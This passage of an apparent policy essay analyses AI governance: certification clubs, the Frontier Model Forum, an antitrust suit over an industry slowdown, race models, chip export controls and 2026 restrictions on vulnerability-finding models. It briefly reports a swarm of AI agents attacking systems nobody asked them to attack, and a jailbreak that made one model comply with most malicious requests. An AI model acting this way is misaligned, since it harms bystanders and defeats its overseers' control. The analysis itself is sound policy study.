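- **Companies** that train models with large amounts of computing power. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed earlier rules.
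- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They would account for their chips, report customers that train frontier models and refuse service to unlicensed developers.

Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 and expected regulators to adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved.

In principle any country could join by adopting and enforcing the rules, although a small group might have to start. The organization would monitor companies for governments that couldn't afford a specialised regulator and asked for help, but those governments would keep the power to punish the companies. This lowers *c* in the membership calculation. Aviation offers a precedent. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped Kyrgyzstan fix safety problems after an ICAO audit in 2016.

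The reward for joining is less certain than the penalty for staying out. Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for access to AI chips and related technology, because exporting countries also have other reasons to refuse. If a state expects compliance to give it only an even chance of access worth 8, that access adds just 4 to the case for joining. The total is then −2, so the state stays out. Exporters that want the standards to spread should therefore say in advance what else a certified country would have to do to get access.

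The import ban would be hard to enforce because a car designed with help from an uncertified model looks the same as any other car. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban, on products made with controlled chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. Restrictions on AI services themselves look more workable, since a government can at least tell companies in its own country which providers they may use.

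The proposal also leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues focused on civilian AI because companies do most frontier development and because they expected arms control to take longer. This focus makes agreement more likely, but a certified country could still run a dangerous military project that no regulator in the scheme would inspect.

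### OpenAI's call for a US-led coalition

OpenAI's proposals changed considerably during 2026. In May its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to build a worldwide body that China might join. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would give access to AI to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. This forum would be a club in Nordhaus's sense, with the products of OpenAI and its competitors as the reward for membership.

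OpenAI published a milder proposal on 21 September 2026. It calls on the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, especially for AI that takes over part of the work of developing its successors. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies, and would build on the government AI institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The proposal also calls for consulting developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and for standards that don't favour particular companies, countries or business models.

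The standards would cover how to measure progress towards self-improving AI, including how much research inside a company happens without people. They would also cover which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents in testing and in the real world on a common scale of severity, as Curi (2026) also reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*.

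OpenAI stressed that the standards wouldn't be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. The September plan therefore has no penalty for staying out, and *a* is close to zero. The lack of a penalty is fine for an incident scale, which needs only coordination, but not for a rule that makes a company stop an automated research process until somebody reviews it.

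National laws could supply the enforcement that an international standard lacks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. If several countries wrote the same international standard into such laws, their developers would face similar duties without an international body having to punish anyone, though countries that didn't pass such laws would still be free-riding.

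China's place in the coalition is unclear. OpenAI proposed to build on other governments' institutes, not China's. But according to Curi, the United States and China were already discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. A shared incident scale could help with that even if China never joined.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further. It proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit is a form of mutual restraint, and a developer that broke it could gain a large advantage, so developers would need a much stronger incentive to comply than the September plan provides.

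### What existing clubs share with outsiders

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint work. A small company with good safety practices therefore can't join unless it also builds a very capable model.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a trick that defeats several models' safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals learn about it. Non-members don't get these warnings, but they can read the Forum's published reports on testing and risk management, and the Forum's members have helped fund grants for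 independent researchers.

It makes sense to keep a warning secret until the affected companies have fixed the problem, but less sense to withhold it from a developer whose model has the same flaw. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three developers that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave failing grades in 2026, did not belong to the Forum when it announced the agreement. The Forum could warn such developers about a specific flaw without admitting them to its other discussions. Software companies routinely warn competitors about flaws they find in the competitors' products.

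Excluding outsiders from the Forum also puts little pressure on them. A careless developer may not value safety warnings enough to change its behaviour to get them. The Forum is better understood as a way for companies to share sensitive information than as a solution to free-riding. OpenAI has separately argued that frontier developers should agree on safety principles and share their safety research. This would help outsiders more if the research were public.

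Governments have a comparable group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States launched it in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The new name describes the network's work more closely, since members compare testing methods and run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in several languages.

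The International Network of AI Safety Institutes publishes methods and findings from its joint testing exercises, so a regulator in a non-member country such as Brazil can use them. Non-members miss the working discussions, a say in what the group tests and any confidential results that members exchange. China was not a founding member, which limits the network's value for setting worldwide standards. Joining doesn't oblige a country to regulate its developers. Countries that stay out don't lose access to models or markets, so the network has little power to make them comply.

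### Whether members would carry out the penalty

Members may threaten to exclude a country and then decide that exclusion isn't worth the lost business. This is a greater problem for AI than in Nordhaus's model, where members make money from the tariff. A member that refuses to sell chips or AI services loses the sale, so each member would prefer that the others refuse instead.

Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate and its free access to other members' markets. Enforcement would then be the default, whereas governments normally have to act to enforce such rules. Existing export-control groups also have "no undercut" policies, under which members don't sell what another member has refused to sell.

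This makes the penalty more credible but the club easier to break up. If a country with a very large market left, membership would be worth less to everyone else, and others might follow. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In the membership calculation, a state that joined for a net 2 would leave if the departure cut the value of access from 8 to below 6. A club that depends on the United States could therefore collapse if a new president withdrew.

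The club also has to know who is breaking the rules. AI development is harder to inspect than an aircraft because companies train models inside data centres that outsiders rarely see, as SiliconANGLE pointed out when it discussed Altman's forum. Reports from data centres about their chips and customers would help, though they would reveal a large undeclared training run more easily than a company's failure to test its model properly.

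### Rivals could form a second club

A country shut out of one club has a reason to help build another. China has proposed an international AI organisation of its own, and anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Either could provide the kind of substitute that cuts the value of access from 8 to 5. The threat of exclusion works best when the club's models are much better than the alternatives, so its strength may change within months.

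Nordhaus's results don't help here, because he allowed only one club to form, partly to keep the calculation manageable. With 15 regions, one possible club means 32,768 combinations of members, compared with about a trillion if several clubs can form. His assumption is reasonable for a single climate treaty, but AI already has competing suppliers and governments.

A second club would do less damage if it also had good safety rules. The two could recognise each other's tests, as countries accept each other's pilot licences when both meet ICAO standards. A supplier that attracts customers by imposing no safety requirements is more worrying. The first club could respond by paying some of the compliance costs or by requiring only what matters most for safety. Nordhaus's failed $100 target also suggests that lowering the cost of compliance would help, since a rule that costs less can be enforced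 with a weaker threat.

### Rules that protect the companies that write them

Leading developers know the most about frontier AI, so a standards body needs their advice. But they also have a reason to support rules that their competitors can't afford. Suppose every model needs tests that cost €20 million. A developer with €10 billion in sales could easily pay, while a start-up with €10 million would have to close, even if its model were too weak to cause much harm.

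Size thresholds reduce this problem. In Trager and colleagues' example, most small developers would need no licence because their models take too little computing power to train. But a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect forbid open-weight releases, which would benefit companies that sell closed models. That benefit is a reason to examine the rule but not enough to reject it, and the rule might still be justified for the most dangerous models.

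Who votes on the rules matters as much as who gives advice. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood products, gives its environmental, social and economic chambers equal voting power, so companies can't pass a rule alone. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, since powerful states might otherwise refuse to join. They would also give seats to other states, technical experts and civil society. OpenAI's September plan offers consultation, which is weaker than a vote.

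### Antitrust law and the subscribers' lawsuit

Companies that agree among themselves to be more careful may break competition law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress for the sake of safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers throughout the United States. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several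 developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked for government support for a worldwide effort.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to a private agreement between the companies, and they will have to show that there was one. Four executives may publicly support the same idea on the same day without having agreed to do anything.

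If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, the companies can't rely on safety alone as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that a group of competitors may not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The risk that AI products might harm people who never bought them doesn't clearly set AI developers apart from the engineers, because a badly designed bridge can also harm people who didn't pay for it.

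Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay suggested that the government mediate safety talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. Warning a competitor about a flaw doesn't reduce what customers can buy, so it carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay new models.

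Instead of granting a formal exemption, regulators could issue guidance on which safety information companies may exchange and which subjects, such as prices and release dates, they should avoid. Guidance would probably be enough for the Frontier Model Forum's warnings. An exemption could protect more ambitious agreements, but companies might also use it to hide ordinary collusion.

Guidance wouldn't prevent customers from suing over a joint slowdown, because it doesn't bind the courts. Developers that want a slowdown would be safer asking a government to require it of all developers. Such a law would also bind companies that had refused to join a voluntary agreement, which are the companies most likely to free-ride. It would reach foreign developers only if other countries passed similar laws or made access to their markets depend on compliance.

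## Keeping rivals behind in order to buy time for safety

A US law that slowed every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. If a careful leader can slow down only while it stays ahead, a longer lead gives it more time for safety work. Excluding rivals from chips, models or research is one way to extend that lead. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one, and export controls add another three months. The careful developer could then spend almost six months testing its next model and still release it first.

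A club excludes outsiders to change their behaviour, but here exclusion only has to slow the rival. Slowing the rival improves safety only if the more careful party is ahead, exclusion lengthens its lead, that party uses the extra time for safety, and the rival does not respond in a way that cancels the gain.

### What supporters want the lead for

Amodei has made the best-known case for a lead, and his reasons have changed. In January 2025, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended US limits on chip sales to China mainly on military grounds. He argued that if China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have extremely capable AI, and China might put more of its talent and industry behind military uses. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one because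 AI can help build better AI. He didn't mention using the lead to do more safety research.

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic added safety to the argument. It warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It called for tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models, which it thought might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts, and expected the talks to go best if the United States was far ahead.

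By September Amodei wanted to slow down. AI had started to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are complex enough to teach researchers something useful. But as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

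*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also argues that states should compete in AI, but that a rival is unlikely to let one of them get very far ahead. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone were about to build superintelligence, and would attack its data centres, first with software and perhaps with weapons. If that forecast is right, seeking a very long lead is dangerous for the leader.

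### A model in which a lead makes the leader safer

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple race model in 2016 that shows why a lead might help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out its mathematics. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, which would destroy everything the teams care about.

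The model also includes how much teams mind losing, or their enmity, *e*, which is the same for every team. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A team that wins with safety *s* gets *s*, and each loser gets (1 − *e*)*s*.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just over Δ below the leader's. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepted defeat. It accepts defeat as long as *es* is no more than Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

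*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Increasing the lead to 0.3 cuts the risk to 40%, which is the simplest form of the argument for keeping rivals behind. Reducing enmity can be just as effective. Halving it to 0.25 with the lead still at 0.2 cuts the risk to 20%. Exclusion may change both the lead and enmity. If it raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk is still 60%.

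More teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is about 42% with two teams, 53% with three and 67% with five. Keeping a third team out of the race would reduce the risk, but an embargo that led another country to start its own project would increase it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. More knowledge can raise the risk. For example, when everyone can see that two teams are almost level, the leader in the model can take hardly any safety precautions without losing its lead.

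Bova and colleagues used the model to study windfall clauses, which could reduce enmity without holding anyone back. Under such a clause, every developer promises in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, so losing the race is less bad. Suppose developers pledge half the prize to causes whose success they regard as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 0.5 then effectively falls to about 0.28, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4. The developers would have to trust the winner to pay, which is a serious weakness when the winner may be extremely powerful.

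The model leaves out the danger from teams that lose. A developer that comes second can still release an unsafe system, and being behind may make it less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this on people. In each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Their unsafe choices depended on early habits, the opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, so a taste for risk alone didn't explain them. Governments and companies may behave differently from people in a game, but policymakers who want to put a careless rival further behind should at least take seriously the possibility that this will make it more careless.

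### How much safety extra time and computing might buy

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to quantify the benefits of more safety work by modelling one developer during an 18-month "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, a developer going at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of the shift at the start, cuts the chance to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

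These are results of a model, not estimates of the real risk. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as in that scenario. The model therefore can't be used to test whether a year of safety research would reduce the risk that much.

The fall from 75% to 51% doesn't require a lead. The developer takes the computing power from its customers, who lose services worth about two months of average use, and every new model arrives on the same date as before. Gan also let the developer slow its capability research by up to 12 months, a limit representing a rival that might overtake it. For the same loss to customers, this improved the result by less than one percentage point. Slowing down becomes more useful if customers can bear a larger loss,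 but a developer that says it needs a longer lead for safety could first use more of its computing power for safety.

Time matters much more in the race modeled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In that model, three competing developers finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with the same 75% risk. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. The 51 extra months are far more than any lead that Anthropic hopes for, and gaining them would require all three developers to slow down. A developer that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its competitors slow only part of the way.

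The first few months of delay remove a fairly small part of the risk. At racing speed, one more month reduces the cumulative hazard, which starts at about 1.39, by 0.083, and later months reduce it by less. Three months would therefore cut the risk from 75% to about 68% at best (1 − e^(−(1.39 − 0.25))). Seven percentage points would be an enormous gain if the model were right, but most of the risk would remain.

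Gan's model of the race also gives a reason to share capability research, which the argument for keeping a lead would keep secret. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so Gan doesn't claim that today's open releases have this effect. Still, the result shows that developers race partly because they hope to gain a lead. Gan cites a related finding from a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

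### How long the lead is

Nobody has measured a lead close to 12 months in 2026. The table compares four estimates.

| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and US models of similar performance | January 2025 | 7–10 months | Amodei |
| Leading Chinese and US models | May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |
| Open-weight and closed models, in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
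| Best open-weight and best public closed models | December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |

The estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the lead is shrinking. Raschka compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models on general benchmarks. The national gap could be smaller than this comparison suggests, because China may have stronger models whose weights aren't public, or larger, because American developers also have unreleased models.

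Suppose the lead is three months and a safety task takes six. If the leader stops capability work until the task is done and the rival keeps its pace, the rival catches up after three months and is three months ahead by the end. The leader could instead work on capability at half speed for six months, but that would use up its lead and leave none for the next task. If the lead were as long as Epoch AI estimates for cybersecurity, the leader could stop capability work and just finish the task before the rival caught up, so the time available depends on which ability the safeguard is for.

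The lead may last longer than this if the rival depends on the leader's progress. *America First* notes that some people who worry China will overtake a slower United States also say that Chinese developers advance by copying public American models. If the second claim is true, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too. For example, if Chinese progress fell to half its usual pace while American developers paused, a three-month lead would last six months. The United States could then get more time without excluding China further.

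The United States appears much further ahead in chip supply than in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If model capabilities closely matched chip supply, Chinese developers would be years behind.

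Anthropic attributes the difference to smuggling and other loopholes in the chip controls, to distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), and to the talent of Chinese researchers. In 2025 Amodei argued that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to hide a million. Smuggling on that scale matters less as training runs get larger, but distillation needs only access to a model and relatively few chips. Tighter chip controls may therefore add little to the lead unless developers also stop distillation.

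Some developers exclude customers partly to keep rivals behind and buy time for safety. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. A ban based on ownership stops a Chinese developer from opening a subsidiary in Singapore to use Claude. But it also shuts out a Chinese-owned shop that wants help with its bookkeeping, and neither can regain access by being more careful. People can evade the ban by disguising their accounts, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

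The chip controls probably slow Chinese developers. Anthropic reports that executives at several of them have complained about a shortage of computing power. Anthropic competes with these developers, but the executives' complaints are fairly credible because they reflect poorly on their own companies' prospects. Nobody knows how far behind the Chinese developers would be without the controls. If they would be two months behind instead of three, supporters of exclusion should credit it with only one extra month for safety.

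### Whether the leader would use the time for safety

American developers are more careful than Chinese ones by some measures. Anthropic reports that when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. But nationality is a rough guide to how careful a developer is. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to both DeepSeek and the American company xAI, so a policy that keeps China behind also protects the lead of a careless American company.

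A company that slows down alone may fall behind domestic competitors even while its country keeps its lead. Anthropic might be three months ahead of every Chinese developer but only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI, so if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers to OpenAI long before a Chinese company caught up. This is why Amodei's plan includes limits on the pace of AI progress that companies in democracies would agree on together, with government support where competition law is an obstacle.

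No such limits exist yet. On 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. Audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work, but each company gains as much as before from moving quickly.

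Political leaders may not want to give up the lead either. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that President Trump, asked about the calls for a slowdown, said that the United States was leading China and that "frankly I want to keep it that way". A government that values the lead for military reasons has a good reason not to let companies give it up. Slowing down by the full amount of the lead would erase it, so Amodei's 2026 plan to do this fits poorly with his 2025 hope that a temporary lead might become durable.

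Companies have commercial reasons to keep going too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. His doubt applies especially to the argument for keeping a lead, because a company can gain customers and investment from exclusion immediately and put off the safety work it promised in return.

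There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A developer that releases a better model shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to spend more, so pursuing a lead can use up some of the time it was supposed to provide.

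A law could make the promise to use a lead for safety more reliable by requiring developers to devote a set share of their computing power to safety, or to finish certain tests before training a stronger model. Without such a rule, exclusion gives the leader more time but lets it decide how to use that time.

### How rivals may respond

A rival that can't buy chips may build its own. Anthropic sees little evidence that China will catch up in advanced chips, but in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Serving customers is usually easier than training a frontier model, so this doesn't show that the controls have failed. But each Chinese chip that replaces an American one weakens any later threat to cut off supplies.

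Countries that are excluded can respond by excluding others. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

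These rules may be partly a response to American controls, but the draft isn't proof of retaliation, since governments have their own reasons to restrict dangerous technology. Its exemptions would leave much of today's exchange intact. The rules would harm safety more if officials applied them to testing methods or monitoring tools, because foreign developers would then lose Chinese safety work as well as Chinese products.

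Export controls can also reduce trust, though this effect is harder to measure. If Chinese officials believe the controls are meant to keep China behind, they may treat a sincere safety proposal as another attempt to do so. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks aggressively adversarial language makes good outcomes less likely. These positions are consistent because a government can refuse to sell chips without announcing that it wants to dominate its rival.

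*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why trust matters. In its model, two companies improve their technology until they choose to stop, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does too. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, and both know the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain point. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, and with very low trust they always do.

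The model gives some support to the argument for keeping rivals behind, because a company with no rival would stop no later than two competing companies, and often earlier. But China still has several strong developers under export controls, so the United States is far from a monopoly. Exclusion can also make it harder for each side to see what the other is doing, for instance if it ends joint research and visits between laboratories. Faster detection doesn't always help in the model, because each company may then wait for the other to stop first, but fast enough detection makes stopping easier to sustain.

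A rival's most serious response would be an attack. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which considered whether Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world have a reason to seek a lead, but the more decisive they expect that lead to be, the more reason a rival has to stop it by force.

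A lead of a few months in ordinary AI products is unlikely to provoke a war. The danger grows with the size of the lead and also depends on how the leader says it will use that lead. Bauschard points out that a lead on benchmarks is different from a military advantage, which depends on factories, energy, trained soldiers and much else. Supporters of exclusion could reduce the danger by saying which abilities they want to delay and for how long.

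### If rivals would race anyway

Supporters can reply that China, or some other rival, would race whatever the United States did. If so, exclusion would provoke little extra racing, and a slower rival would be better than a faster one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which coming second is so bad that players go ahead however large the shared catastrophe might be. In such a race, neither side can make the other stop by pointing to the danger.

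Other work is more favorable to restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than they seem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how countries might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. The disagreement is largely about how much a country gains by coming first and loses by coming second, which no one can observe in advance. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 both Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a slowdown if everyone else joined. This suggests that companies, at least, race partly because others do.

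Even if the reply is right about China, the lead is not enough on its own. A rival that is six months behind will reach the same dangerous abilities six months later, and could then cause a disaster that harms everyone. In the earlier example of four developers, most of the remaining risk came from the one that lacked the safety method. Similarly, if the leader uses its lead to find such a method but doesn't share it, much of the risk will remain.

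The rival may need help with safety more than the leader does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries, assumes that the follower is six months behind and that its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If that assumption is roughly right, a country that withholds its safety findings will face a rival that is dangerous and slow to become safer.

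The United States could restrict chip exports and still publish methods for testing and monitoring advanced models, except those that would also speed up a rival's capability research. Amodei's account of a "race to the top" includes publishing safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them.

Chip controls could also buy time as leverage for a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. This would turn an embargo into conditional exclusion. It is more promising than trying to stay ahead indefinitely, because a mutual slowdown could last longer than a three-month lead. But the United States would have to verify China's compliance and give up some of its advantage in return, and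 Trump has said he wants to keep the lead.

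## The 2026 restrictions on AI models that find software flaws

In June 2026 the United States extended its export controls from AI chips to two Anthropic models. Both models used the same underlying system, which finds software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The controls on the models lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's own limits on who may use its strongest model began earlier and remain in place. Together, the government controls and Anthropic's limits are the best real test so far of whether restricting access to a model makes people safer.

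### Why the same ability helps both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never intended. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit the mistake has to find it first, so a model that finds vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. By contrast, a classifier that blocks questions about nuclear weapons helps almost nobody but defenders.

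A flaw in shared software can endanger many organizations at once. Mythos Preview, the first of these models, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that many devices use to encrypt their connections. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have used it to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. A bank that had never heard of wolfSSL could have lost customers' money this way. Once the library's maintainers released a fix, any device maker could install it for free, so the fix is a public good. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it in more danger for a while.

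The argument for restricting such a model is that it gives defenders a head start. Suppose a set of widely used programs contains 1,000 serious flaws, and attackers will get an equally good model in six months. If maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month, 400 will remain when attackers get the model. If they can repair only 20 a month, 880 will remain, even if the model finds every flaw immediately. Giving more defenders access might raise repairs to 150 a month, but it would also make a leak more likely. Wider access would still leave fewer than 400 flaws if attackers took more than four months to get the model.

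### Project Glasswing and those it left out

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly and launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders this head start. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme began with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The partners identified over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. By June, roughly 200 organisations had access, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

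Organizations responsible for other people's security weren't guaranteed access to the model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect everything from banks to power plants, had no access in April, although some other government agencies were already using the model. Anthropic was in effect deciding which public agencies could see the new danger for themselves.

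The European Union also lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI offered the European Commission a model of its own while EU officials were pressing Anthropic for access. After a meeting with the Commission on 29 May, Anthropic invited the EU to arrange access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that ENISA did not yet have active access and that the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model.

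### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it for defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

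The order didn't cover every version. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, according to Constantin. ENISA lost its promised place and had to keep waiting. News reports described the agency as cut off, but it had not yet started to use the model. European officials then had to negotiate with Washington as well as Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

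### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

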